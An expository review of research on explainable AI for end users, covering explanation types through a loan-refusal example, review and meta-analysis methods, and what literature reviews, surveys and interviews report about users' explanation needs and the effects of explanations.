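# What end users need from explainable AI, and what explanations do for them: the findings of literature reviews

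## Background: explanations, end users and how reviews reach their findings

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and interfaces that explain how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. XAI attracts interest because many of the most accurate predictive models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, yet banks and hospitals act on their predictions. Computer scientists have developed many techniques for producing explanations. Well over a hundred user studies now provide evidence on whether these explanations give end users (people who did not build the system) what they need, and whether they improve anyone's understanding or decisions.

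The idea of explaining a system's output is older than the current models. Expert systems, programs built mainly in the 1970s and 1980s from rules that human specialists supplied, could display the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Researchers sorted these displays into types that still appear in experiments, such as a trace of the reasoning, a justification for it, or a definition of the system's terms. Experiments on how the displays affected users came slowly. The earliest of the 107 experiments in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and Peters, 2026) is a 2001 study by Mao and Benbasat, though the review's search began at the year 2000 and would have missed anything older. A few studies of recommender systems followed in 2007 and 2008, but there were few others until 2018, when the number of experiments began to rise steeply. *How to explain AI systems to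 end users* (Laato, Tiainen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 studies, and Haque and colleagues (2023) reviewed 58. An early statistical pooling of effects on decisions, by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), used nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used 27.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a five-year loan of 20,000 euros. The applicant has a steady income, two existing loans and one missed payment. A model trained on past applications recommends refusal, a clerk sees the recommendation, and the bank turns the applicant down. The common kinds of explanation would account for this refusal in quite different ways.

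| Kind of explanation | What it would show about this loan | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The running loans count heavily towards refusal and the missed payment about half as much; income counts slightly towards approval | Why this result? |
| Counterfactual | For a loan of 14,000 euros, the model would have recommended approval | What would have to change? |
| Example-based | Three past applicants with similar figures, two refused and one approved | What happened in similar cases? |
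| Confidence score | The model's confidence in the refusal is 68% | How sure is the system? |
| General account of the model | The model uses eleven facts about each applicant; over all applications, income matters most | How does the system work? |

The case is invented, but experiments use similar ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people a series of loan requests to accept or reject, with explanations produced by software typical of the field. The feature attributions came from SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. SHAP estimates how far each fact about the applicant moved the model's output, and in which direction, and the interface showed the results as coloured bars. For the counterfactuals, a program called DiCE searched for altered versions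 of the application that would flip the prediction, and the interface showed three of them. For the examples, the interface showed the three past requests with figures closest to those in the current one. Cau and Spano also tested if-then rules, such as "if the applicant has more than one running loan and asks for over 15,000, refuse", using software that looked for rules matching the model's output at least 95% of the time.

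All of these describe the model without establishing that the refusal was right, since an attribution can be perfectly faithful to the model even when the decision is bad.

A local explanation covers a single output, here the refusal of this request, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all its outputs. The two can differ without contradicting each other. In the table, income matters most across all applications, but the running loans decided this case. Feature attribution can be local or global, since averaging the local contributions over many applicants gives a global ranking.

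Researchers do not apply these labels uniformly. Haag classifies example-based explanations as global, because similar cases illustrate the model's behaviour, but Cau and Spano displayed similar cases to explain a single request. Haag also groups a form of rule-based explanation with counterfactuals, while Cau and Spano separate the two. The inconsistency is greater for confidence scores, which Reinhard and colleagues treat as a kind of explanation, while noting that they give no insight into the system's reasoning. Cau and Spano showed confidence scores to everyone who received a prediction, so "adding an explanation" in their experiment means adding something to a confidence score. Two reviews that report on "counterfactuals", or on explanations in general, can therefore be counting different studies. Sorting explanations by the user's question is somewhat more consistent, and *Human-Centered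 Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual questions as how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else.

Researchers developed most of these categories for models that output a class or a number. A language model may present a written chain of reasoning with its answer, and Reinhard and colleagues call for new explanation types for such systems.

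### Two senses of "end user"

Laato and colleagues count both the clerk, who uses the model, and the applicant, who is subject to it, as end users. The distinction hardly matters on a streaming service, where viewers both use the recommender and receive its choices, but it matters a good deal in the bank. The clerk sees hundreds of recommendations, can override them, and has to notice the wrong ones. The applicant, whom researchers call a decision subject, sees one result and cannot override it, but may want to reapply or contest the refusal. A counterfactual about the size of the loan gives the applicant something to act on, but it gives the clerk little help in judging whether the refusal was sound.

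Experiments often use participants who are not the real end users. Cau and Spano recruited people through an online platform to play the loan clerk, and their average experience with loan approval was 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations, such as "even if you had asked for 2,000 less, the bank would still have refused". Its participants read 32 loan scenarios and picked which of two messages from a bank official would be more useful to the customer. They were neither clerks nor applicants, so they had to guess what an applicant would find useful.

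### Need, preference and effect

An explanation need, in the strict sense, is information that a person requires for some purpose. For example, an applicant who plans to reapply needs to know which changes would alter the result. The applicant may also have a preference about how the explanation is presented, such as a short, friendly sentence rather than a list of figures. If the explanation helps the applicant submit a better application, that is an effect, which can be established only by observing what people do or know afterwards.

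The literature on software requirements uses "need" more loosely. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), a need arises whenever somebody with a stake in the software wants an explanation. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) limits the word to a gap in knowledge that users express in their feedback, either directly as a question or implicitly through confusion or surprise. Both definitions start from what people express, so it matters how researchers ask. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), people tend to say yes when a researcher offers them a particular explanation, since accepting seems to have no downside, while an open question makes them guess what they might have wanted.

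A development team can do little with a user's need until someone writes it as an explainability requirement. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that such a requirement must capture who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and by what criteria a tester can check it. "Refused applicants should understand the decision" identifies who needs the explanation but little else. A tester could check a more specific requirement, such as "The refusal letter names at least one change to the application that would have led to approval." Obaidi and colleagues also allow for requirements that change the system so that users no longer need an explanation.

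People can like an explanation that does not help them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed this in *Beyond Satisfaction*, where 189 participants chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then completed ten test cases without help. During practice, one group of 63 also received explanations with real information about how the best age depends on the circumstances. Another received "placebic" explanations, which looked like explanations but contained nothing new, and the remaining group received none. Participants rated the useful and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones made significantly smaller errors than those who read the placebic ones. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without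 explanations (p = 0.07), although they earned more bonus pay than either other group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that satisfaction ratings miss a real difference than that explanations are better than none. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations also raised performance, while survey ratings did not differ significantly.

People can also prefer explanations that don't help them perform best, even when every explanation has real content. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in words, maps of feature importance and decision trees among 30 participants. Those who favoured the maps did not perform best with them, though such a small study could easily miss a modest link between preference and performance. Conversely, Cau and Spano's participants rated counterfactuals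 as harder to understand than feature attributions but seemed to decide more accurately with them. That gain was significant only in a follow-up analysis, not in the planned test, so it is little more than a lead for later experiments.

### How a systematic review works

A systematic review searches for studies, selects them and codes their contents by a stated procedure that others could repeat. For example, Laato and colleagues began their review in October 2020 by running a fixed set of search terms through two databases. The searches returned 723 and 325 records, which came to 808 after duplicates were removed. One author then checked titles and abstracts against written criteria, such as that the study had to be empirical, and discarded 620 records. Reading the remaining 188 in full left 19, and the reference lists of those 19 led to six more, for a total of 25.

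The team then coded each study, recording its method, sample and user group and labelling every goal of explanation that it had measured or investigated. They merged labels with nearly the same meaning, such as "intelligibility" and "understandability", until a handful of themes remained. They then summarised in words what the studies under each theme had found.

Other researchers can repeat a review's steps, which is its main advantage over an expert's selection of favourite papers. But the reviewers' choices still shape the result. Reinhard and colleagues searched 20 selected journals and conferences, while Zhang and colleagues searched eight databases, so the two teams collected different studies. When reviewers derive themes by coding what studies measured, those themes also reflect what researchers thought worth measuring. If most studies measure trust, it will emerge as a leading goal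 of explanation whether or not users need it.

### What a meta-analysis adds

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate. A systematic review need not contain one. Cochrane, the organisation whose handbook guides systematic reviews in medicine, advises against quoting an average when results vary considerably, especially when they point in opposite directions. Pooling also requires studies that are similar enough. Haag accepted only experiments that had a control group, assigned each participant to a single condition, and scored decisions as right or wrong. These and several other criteria reduced 786 records from databases and 223 from citation searches to 27 articles reporting 33 studies. Haag excluded eight articles because a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average, could not be obtained.

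The standard deviation is indispensable because experiments score people on different scales. The standardised mean difference (SMD) puts them on a common one:

SMD = (average with explanation − average without explanation) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. Suppose 50 clerks with explanations judge 74% of loan cases correctly on average, 50 clerks without them judge 71% correctly, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points in each group. The SMD is (74 − 71) / 10 = 0.3. If another experiment scores people out of 20 and finds a difference of 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 2, its SMD is also 0.3. Both results are now on the same scale, so a review can average them. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

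Cohen's d, the simple version of this ratio, is biased in small samples. *Evaluation of various estimators for standardized mean difference in meta-analysis* (2021) explains that a variant called Hedges' g removes the bias with a correction factor. With ten clerks in each group, the correction would lower 0.30 to about 0.29. Haag used Hedges' g. Even with this correction, the SMD depends on how varied the participants are. If the clerks' scores had a spread of 15 points instead of 10, the same gain of three percentage points would have given an SMD of 0.2. Cochrane cautions that the method assumes differences in spread between studies come from the measuring scales, when they may come from the participants.

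Studies of the same question rarely agree exactly, and some of the disagreement is the luck of who happened to take part. Heterogeneity is the disagreement beyond that. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between study results that chance does not account for:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q × 100%

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of each result's squared distance from the pooled average, with more weight on the more precise results. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be near k − 1 and I² near zero. Haag's comparison of AI advice with and without explanations had 68 results and a Q of 133.48, so I² is (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or 50%. In Cochrane's rough guide, 30% to 60% is moderate and 75% to 100% is considerable. The guide's bands overlap deliberately because the importance of an I² value also depends on the size and direction of the effects.

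When results are heterogeneous, analysts usually fit a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average effect. The confidence interval shows only how uncertain that average is, so with enough studies it can be narrow even if explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others.

Cochrane points out that studies can have consistent results and still all be flawed. Reviewers therefore rate each study's risk of bias, meaning how far faults in its design or reporting could have distorted its result. Haag used a tool called RoB 2, which covers five areas: how the experimenters assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the intended treatment, whether outcome data are missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns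 and 4 as high risk. The most common fault was too little information about how participants were assigned to groups. The ratings also involve judgement. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only shortcoming was the lack of a plan published in advance, reasoning that researchers in many areas seldom publish such plans. A stricter assessor would have rated fewer studies as low risk.

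## What reviews say end users want from an explanation

Two teams have reviewed user studies to work out what end users want from explanations. Laato and colleagues drew on the 25 studies from their 2020 search. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, searched in July 2022 and narrowed 1,707 articles to 58. Both teams coded what other researchers had measured, observed or recommended, so some of the needs they report come from users and others from the researchers who studied them.

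### Five goals, and the evidence on trust

Laato and colleagues sorted the outcomes that researchers had examined into five goals for explanations. A study could count towards several goals, and one, of an automated cooking assistant, counted towards none.

| Goal | Meaning | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Users form an accurate idea of how the system works | 15 |
| Trustworthiness | Users believe that the system is honest and works as intended | 10 |
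| Transparency | The system discloses information about its data and workings | 7 |
| Controllability | Users feel in control of the system | 3 |
| Fairness | Users feel that the system's decisions are right and just | 2 |

Fairness may matter a great deal to refused loan applicants even though only two studies examined it. Users plausibly want to understand and control a system, but trust is often a goal that the system's owner has for them. For example, a bank gains if its clerks trust a good model, but the clerks need to know when to trust it.

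Laato and colleagues treat the goals as interlinked. For example, they infer from a study of Netflix users that people will feel more in control if explanations help them understand the system accurately. In that study, Ngo and colleagues (2020) interviewed ten people who knew the service well. Some thought it used far more information about them than it did, while others had not realised that it used other viewers' data. The inference is plausible, but ten interviews without a comparison group cannot establish it. Oh and colleagues (2018) found a more direct wish for control among 30 people who used a drawing program with AI features. Participants wanted to lead the drawing themselves and to have the program explain itself when they asked.

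The evidence on trust is weaker than the ten studies in the table might suggest. The review grew out of a master's thesis by one of its co-authors, *To whom to explain and what?* (Tiainen, 2021), which covered the review's 25 studies and four more about developers. The thesis concludes that the explanations then available had a "relatively small or even non-existing" effect on users' trust.

Tiainen drew this conclusion mainly from three pieces of research. In one, explanations helped people understand a university admissions model without making them trust it more. In another, greater transparency did not raise users' trust in an art recommender. The third, a set of experiments by Yin and colleagues (2019), used a model that predicted the outcome of speed dates. The experiments varied the accuracy figures that participants saw and did not test the effect of explaining the predictions, so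 they are poor evidence about explanations. By contrast, two experiments by one German research group found that people trusted a system more when an animated figure presented its explanations. Tiainen described the sample as tiny and called for more research. In early 2021, then, there was no good evidence that explanations reliably raised trust, and little evidence that they failed to.

In their 2022 article, Laato and colleagues are more optimistic than the thesis. They call the findings on trust promising and cite the speed-dating experiments as part of the support. But they also report that participants in those experiments did not trust the model more even when it was more accurate than they were, so the thesis's more cautious view fits the studies better.

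### Sixteen recommendations

Laato and colleagues also extracted every explicit or implicit design recommendation they could find in the 25 studies and merged the similar ones. One of the resulting 16 recommendations is general, and the others concern when, how or what to explain. The last column below shows the number of studies they list in support of each.

| Group | Recommendation | Studies |
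|---|---|---|
| General | Fit the explanation to the context, as no single solution suits everyone | 7 |
| When | Explain on request, not all the time | 5 |
| How | Personalise explanations | 6 |
| How | Consider visual explanations | 4 |
| How | Acknowledge that there are trade-offs | 4 |
| How | Consider users' possible misconceptions | 3 |
| How | Link explanations to users' existing picture of the system | 2 |
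| How | Strengthen users' curiosity about the system | 2 |
| How | Make explanations visible and easy to find | 1 |
| How | Use metaphors | 1 |
| How | Support users' own thinking | 1 |
| How | Give access to source data | 1 |
| How | Generalise from past cases instead of citing a particular one | 1 |
| What | Consider which part of the system to explain | 2 |
| What | Explain unfavourable decisions | 1 |
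| What | Communicate the system's uncertainty | 3 |

Six of the 16 recommendations are each based on a single study, and some of those studies are very small. The advice to explain unfavourable decisions comes from Putnam and Conati (2019), who had nine university students try a tutoring program. The advice to use metaphors comes from the ten Netflix interviews. The advice on supporting users' thinking and the advice on source data both come only from Wang and colleagues (2019), who developed a diagnostic tool with 14 medical professionals. Laato and colleagues say the recommendation about curiosity is mentioned most often, but they list two studies for it and seven for the one about context.

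The advice with the most support is also the hardest to act on. Seven studies support the claim that context matters, but a tester could hardly check whether a product follows this advice. Six studies support personalisation, which raises the question of what a system should adapt to. People differ in their technical knowledge, their existing beliefs about AI and their goals, and a system would need some way to learn these before it could adjust its explanations.

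Some of the recommendations also conflict. A metaphor can make a model easier to understand but give people a wrong idea of how it works, and designers are supposed to watch for such misconceptions. Access to source data may reassure a doctor, but Wang and colleagues noted that it could also let someone extract sensitive information or reverse-engineer the model. Laato and colleagues recognise the problem, so the list includes a recommendation to acknowledge trade-offs.

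They also urge practitioners to measure the effect of any recommendation they adopt. This is sensible, since a design recommendation based on interviews may not work. Seven of the 25 studies ended with a call to test their findings in real settings.

### Four dimensions of need

Haque and colleagues took their four categories of need from Wixom and Todd's 2005 model of information quality, rather than deriving them from the studies they reviewed. The model describes how users judge the information a system gives them, and its four dimensions are format, completeness, accuracy and currency. They then searched the 58 studies for material that fit each dimension.

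Format is how an explanation presents its content. A news recommender, for example, might combine a written explanation with a graph of how its output changes as one input varies. Completeness means giving users all the information they need, including more detail if they ask. Haque and colleagues suggest that explanations from banking systems, such as those that handle loan applications, should cover personal details, credit history and employment history as well as how the algorithm works.

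Accuracy is how accurate users perceive the information to be. Examples are a medical system that shows how certain it is of a prediction and a tutoring program that shows a confidence value so that students can decide whether to accept its advice. Currency is how up to date the information seems. Haque and colleagues give the example of a lender, which should use an applicant's latest financial history.

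Haque and colleagues chose the four dimensions in advance, from a model older than every study they reviewed, so their review cannot show that users' needs actually fall into these four kinds. Another model would have given a different list, and they mention one from 1996 that could supply further dimensions. Some needs have no obvious place among the four. Users of navigation systems, for instance, wanted to accept or reject a suggested decision. Haque and colleagues discuss this under usability, as an effect of explanations, but it looks more like something users need from the system.

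Two of the dimensions also don't fit explanations well. One is currency, whose examples mostly concern the data behind a decision, or even the product itself, as when a film service recommends recent films. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a credit record that is a year out of date. An explanation that cites the old record correctly accounts for the refusal, and the fault is in the data. The bank's clerk may well need the explanation to give the record's date, but that is different from needing a recent record.

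The accuracy dimension is similarly ambiguous because it covers two different needs. A user may want to know how likely the system's prediction is to be wrong, which a confidence value estimates, or may want an explanation that correctly describes how the system reached that prediction. A model could be right, with 90% confidence, while its explanation pointed to the wrong inputs.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had not measured the four dimensions for explanations, and that researchers might have to develop questionnaires for this from scratch. Designers can still use the dimensions as a checklist, but no test has yet confirmed that they describe what users need.

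### What the coding can and cannot support

Haque and colleagues write that users in many fields need or prefer a mixture of formats, but the way they coded individual studies gives little basis for comparing a mixture with a single format. Their summary table has 58 entries, two of which repeat studies listed elsewhere in it. They label 53 entries "hybrid", which usually means a mixture of text and visuals, and the other five "graphical". No entry is text alone or speech alone.

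The "hybrid" label even hides comparisons that researchers made. One of the German experiments compared text, speech and an animated figure, but the table lists it only as hybrid. The table gives the same label to the speed-dating experiments, which manipulated accuracy figures, and to Brennen's (2020) interviews with company founders, investors and others about what they wanted from explainable AI in general.

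The table also has a column for effects, mainly trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness. This column shows which outcome a study examined, not whether explanations improved it. For example, the art-recommender experiment is labelled "trust", although it found that transparency did not increase trust. Haque and colleagues also propose a framework in which the four dimensions influence the five effects, which in turn influence whether people adopt and use AI. They present it as a source of hypotheses for later research and do not test these links statistically in the review.

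The two reviews also do not independently confirm each other. At least 24 of the 25 studies in the earlier review recur in the later one's table, and Haque and colleagues cite the remaining study in their text. The reviews share an author, Najmul Islam. Haque and colleagues also adapted their five effects from the earlier review's five goals, replacing controllability with usability, which is why both reviews name understanding, trust, transparency and fairness.

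The later review adds about 30 studies, nearly all from 2020 to 2022. Not all of them concern end users. Tiainen had placed one, by Liao and colleagues (2020), among the studies of developers. But the additions qualify some of the earlier advice. Laato and colleagues recommend generalising from past cases instead of citing a particular one, based on research with an imagined self-driving car. Recruiters in a 2021 study by Li and colleagues, however, wanted to see similar past hires, which could help them spot bias in the system's recommendations. Both findings could be right, since a recruiter checking for bias needs past cases for a different purpose than a passenger who wants to know why the car braked.

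### Completeness against conciseness

The two reviews seem to disagree about how much an explanation should contain. Haque and colleagues list completeness as one of the four dimensions of end users' needs, but Laato and colleagues conclude that conciseness and understandability matter more to end users than completeness.

The claim that explanations should be concise rests on limited evidence. Laato and colleagues make this claim when discussing two studies of how fair people found automated decisions, in which participants valued short explanations when the decisions were uncontroversial. When discussing trust, they report that explanations for medical professionals should be as complete as possible. Tiainen contrasts clinicians, who would rather have too much information than too little, with fraud specialists in banking, who want a small selection because they have to decide quickly.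 However, the evidence on fraud specialists comes from interviews with three people at one Austrian bank.

Haque and colleagues do not favour showing everything either. They warn that too much information can overload people and reduce both understanding and trust, and they recommend that the information shown automatically be minimal but adequate. By completeness they mean all the *required* information, which may be much less than all the available information. This definition narrows the disagreement, but it also makes completeness less useful as a guide, because everybody can agree that an explanation should contain whatever the user requires and still disagree about what that is.

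A system can keep its explanation short and offer more detail on request. A bank's system could show the clerk one line, such as "Refused mainly because of two running loans", with one button that opens the full list of contributing facts and another that shows similar cases. The clerk could then skip the detail in routine cases and consult it in doubtful ones. Laato and colleagues recommend something like this, citing five studies, and so do Haque and colleagues, who code about three-quarters of their entries as involving explanations both alongside the recommendation and on request.

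The support is weaker than these numbers suggest. Three of the five studies date from 2008 and 2009. Laato and colleagues describe the methods of all five but mention no comparison between showing an explanation on request and showing the same explanation permanently. One of the five is a survey by Chazette and Schneider (2020) of 107 people, most of them in Brazil, about explanations in software such as navigation systems. According to Tiainen, its respondents wanted explanations only when they asked for them. But Haque and colleagues code it as a study of explanations that appear with the recommendation, which casts some doubt on the whole timing column.

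Even if people do like having detail on request, someone still has to choose what to show first, and most users may never read further. If the clerk's screen names the running loans but shows the model's uncertainty only when the clerk presses a button, the short explanation omits the best reason for a second look. A clerk who trusts the system too much is also the least likely to press the button. Users can also miss further detail because they do not realise it exists, hence the recommendation to make explanations easy to find.

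Starting with a shallow explanation and offering more on request also suits some situations better than others. Haque and colleagues note that people in self-driving cars need prompt, automatic explanations because they may have to decide quickly. An applicant refused by letter can't click for more detail, and asking the bank for it takes effort and perhaps some confidence. Experts may object to the order of the information. Tiainen points out that Wang and colleagues advised letting clinicians reason forward from the data, contrary to the common advice to begin with a shallow explanation.

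Another reason not to assume that optional detail is harmless comes from a study of eight primary-care staff. Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that fuller explanations increased trust but also encouraged overreliance, while shorter ones left people relying more on themselves, which could also lead to wrong diagnoses. With so few participants this is only a warning, but it suggests that the right amount of detail depends partly on how that detail changes decisions, which users cannot easily judge when a researcher asks what they would like to see.

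Giving explanations on request therefore resolves the part of the conflict that concerns crowded screens. Designers still have to find out, for each task, what users need to know before making a decision.

### What the 2025 reviews confirm and change

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews the design of the parts of a system through which people see explanations and interact with them. The team searched three databases between June and December 2024 and narrowed 7,084 records to 146 papers. Each paper had to involve a user study and an explanation algorithm, and its system had to use AI or at least have been planned with AI in mind. The search covered only papers from 2013 onward, so the review leaves out the oldest studies behind the recommendation to explain on request.

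Much of the earlier advice reappears in this newer literature. Cappuccio and colleagues found design guidelines in 90 of the papers. Common ones include using plain language, conveying the system's confidence and limitations, taking account of how users already picture the system, and personalising explanations. Cappuccio and colleagues also recommend adjusting the depth of an explanation to the user's expertise and disclosing information gradually, with both summaries and detail available, which is much the same compromise on length that the earlier reviews reached.

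The main change is that users can interact more with explanations. In the earlier reviews, they mostly choose whether to see an explanation, or more of it. The interfaces in the 2025 review let them do much more, such as filter the information, compare views, question the model or try out "what if" changes. A loan clerk could lower the amount from 20,000 to 14,000 euros and see whether the recommendation changed. A longer written explanation might never have answered that question. Exploring it this way also takes more work, because the clerk has to think of the right change to try.

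Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones, and interpret this as a growing emphasis on user engagement. But every paper had to match a search for "interface" or a word beginning with "interact", which favoured interactive systems, so the ratio does not show that users prefer interaction. A fair test would give some people an interactive explanation and others a static one with the same content, then compare what they understood and decided.

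The newer review is more informative about format, because it separates kinds of presentation that Haque and colleagues mostly combined. Visual explanations appear 76 times and textual ones 50 times, with heatmaps and bar charts among the most common visuals. Natural-language explanations, which Cappuccio and colleagues count separately from text, appear six times, and audio appears three times. Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that combining text and visuals may be most effective, since the literature seems to prefer it. But these counts show what designers built, and are very little evidence of which format serves users best. The review also offers little guidance for systems that people use through conversation, because it found so few natural-language explanations.

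The outcomes that researchers measured have changed less than the interfaces. Trust is again the most common, with 33 counts, followed by understandability with 30 and usability with 24. Task performance has 14 and transparency only eight. Control and fairness, two of the five goals in the 2022 review, are not among the 14 most common outcomes. The absence of control is odd, because giving users control is one of the main principles that Cappuccio and colleagues extract from the guidelines. Designers often seem to recommend it without measuring whether users have, or feel they have, more control.

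The review also covers a broader group than end users. Its coding of user types has 48 counts for domain experts, 38 for non-experts, 22 for AI experts and 21 for users whose type the researchers did not specify. An AI expert debugging a model may want filters and linked charts that would slow down a loan clerk. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that solutions that look effective to developers are often not ideal for end users, and recommend involving users in the design.

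The 2025 survey of interactive information systems by Zhang and colleagues supports judging an explanation's completeness by whether it answers the user's question. Its list of the questions that explanations answer closely resembles one that Haque and colleagues give when discussing completeness, but Haque and colleagues' list leaves out "how-to", the question of what to do to get a different result. That is a serious omission for a refused applicant. A clerk who suspects a mistake is more likely to ask why the model recommended refusal and why it did not recommend approval. Either of them could get a short explanation that is complete for their purpose, or a very long one that never answers their question.

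## Asking users directly: interviews, surveys and app reviews

Designers need to know what questions users have before they can write explanations that answer them. Researchers have tried to identify these questions by describing imagined systems to people, interviewing them about products they know, surveying them about what had recently confused them, and reading their complaints in app stores. Each method misses some questions because people report only what they notice, remember and think is worth mentioning.

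### Questions as a starting point

Lim and Dey (2009) studied context-aware systems, which adjust their behaviour to things they sense, such as the user's location. They gave many participants scenarios involving such systems and collected their questions. Participants asked about the system's inputs and outputs, how it worked, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if circumstances changed, how certain it was, and how they could control it. In later work, Lim and Dey found that people with the same goal can ask different questions. To learn how a mobile app would behave in a new situation, people could ask "what if", or they could put the app in that situation and ask why it behaved as it did.

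Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted this approach to machine learning. They listed the explanations that existing techniques could produce and the questions each could answer. They then added questions that a plain description can answer, about the training data, the output and the model's performance. The resulting question bank has nine types of question, illustrated here with the refused loan.

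| Type | Question about the loan | Explanation that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model judge applications? | Feature importance over all applications, or rules that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did it recommend refusing this one? | Feature attribution, or similar cases with the same result |
| Why not | Why didn't it recommend approval? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if the applicant asked for less? | Display of how the prediction changes with the amount |
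| How to be that | What is the smallest change that would lead to approval? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering the refusal? | Rule that guarantees the refusal, or similar refused cases |
| Input | What data did the developers train the model on? | Description of the data |
| Output | What does the recommendation mean? | Description of the output |
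| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy figures |

The table lists counterfactuals twice, but the two questions call for different kinds. A clerk asking why the model did not recommend approval can learn something from "if the applicant were ten years older", but an applicant asking how to get approved cannot use that answer.

Liao and her co-authors tried out the question bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. They extracted 170 user questions from the interviews, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, they set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products in general and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms. The coverage is fairly good for a list that started from available techniques. But the questions came from designers, who may have forgotten some of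 the users' questions or never heard them.

The designers were more informative about why users ask. One, who worked on a tool for managing supply chains, said that users had to know why the system predicted a late delivery because the reason determined what they did next. For example, they might solve a small problem with a quick call, but they could do nothing about the weather. The same designer called a 67% confidence score "stupid and hard to use" because people do not normally state their confidence as a number. Users' questions also changed with experience. New users wanted to know about the training data and its limitations, while in daily work users asked about individual results. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) bases a design method on users' questions, which guide both the choice of technique and the later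 evaluation.

However, people do not ask about things they wrongly believe they understand. *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems* (Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler, 2020) found that the ten Netflix users mentioned in the previous section were often uncertain or confused about how the service chose its recommendations. Their accounts varied widely, but all included the same four steps: the service collects data, infers a profile of the viewer, compares profiles or films, and generates recommendations. Many recommenders do work roughly this way, and the users' mistakes were in the details, such as which data the service used. A viewer who is sure that Netflix uses some piece of personal information has no reason to ask whether it does. Designers are more likely to discover such a mistake by asking people to describe how the system works than by asking what they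 would like to know.

### How many needs concern the algorithm?

Liao's question bank assumes that people want to know about a model, but Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) made no such assumption in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*. In early 2023 they asked 84 people what had frustrated or confused them about the three programs each had used most recently, and whether they had any questions about the software. They avoided asking which explanations people wanted. Three researchers found 315 explicit or implicit needs in the answers and sorted them into five categories.

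Two later studies from the same research group in Hannover used these categories. For *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters and colleagues surveyed 66 people in late 2024, again about recently used programs, and found 163 needs. For *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath and colleagues had 13 employees of one German company read 12 use case tables, which describe step by step what the user does and how the system responds. Six tables were for Microsoft Teams and six for Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids. The employees wrote a note wherever they wanted something explained, which produced 153 needs.

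| What the need concerns | Survey, 2023 | Survey, 2024 | Use case tables, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: how to do or find something | 50.5% | 60.7% | 34.0% |
| System behaviour: what the software does and why | 30.2% | 21.5% | 43.8% |
| Domain knowledge: terms and the subject matter | 8.6% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| User interface: why it looks as it does | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

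Explainable AI usually deals with algorithms and their outputs, which are a subcategory of system behaviour. Only 15 of the 315 needs in the 2023 survey (4.8%) fell into this subcategory. Requests for help with operating the software were seven times as common.

The survey is weak evidence that people rarely need AI explained, because most of the programs in it were everyday tools such as messengers, email and office software, and few of them made important decisions about anyone. The coding may also have placed some needs that involve algorithms in another subcategory, unexpected system behaviour, which made up 15.9% of the needs. A user who is surprised by a result may not know or care that an algorithm produced it. The counts also do not measure importance. Someone may wonder every week where a program saves its files and only once why a bank refused a loan, but the second question probably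 matters more.

The proportions also vary with the type of software. Interaction accounted for 75% of the needs in programs for productivity and creative work, where people have many tools to learn, but only 39.5% in entertainment and education. Privacy and security made up 13.6% of the needs in communication software and did not come up in productivity software. Some of these groups are small, with only 44 needs for productivity and creative work.

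The method probably affects the results too. System behaviour ranked above interaction only in the use case study, and Burgath and colleagues suggest this is because the tables explicitly describe what the system does. Familiarity may also have affected the number of needs. The study found 105 needs for Envilio and only 48 for Teams, although the Teams tables had slightly more steps. The employees used Teams every day, while the company had only recently introduced Envilio.

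Privacy was more prominent in focus groups about recommender systems. For *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023) brought together 30 people aged 19 to 35, most of them students, in five groups to discuss recommendations for products, housing and films. The three main themes were explanations of how the system used personal data, non-technical explanations tailored to the user (with more detail on request), and explanations that people could accept as authentic and reliable. Privacy was a natural topic because recommenders depend heavily on personal data. But the facilitator also invited requests by asking which information participants would like to see with a recommendation. Their answers don't show whether anyone had wondered about these things while shopping or choosing a film.

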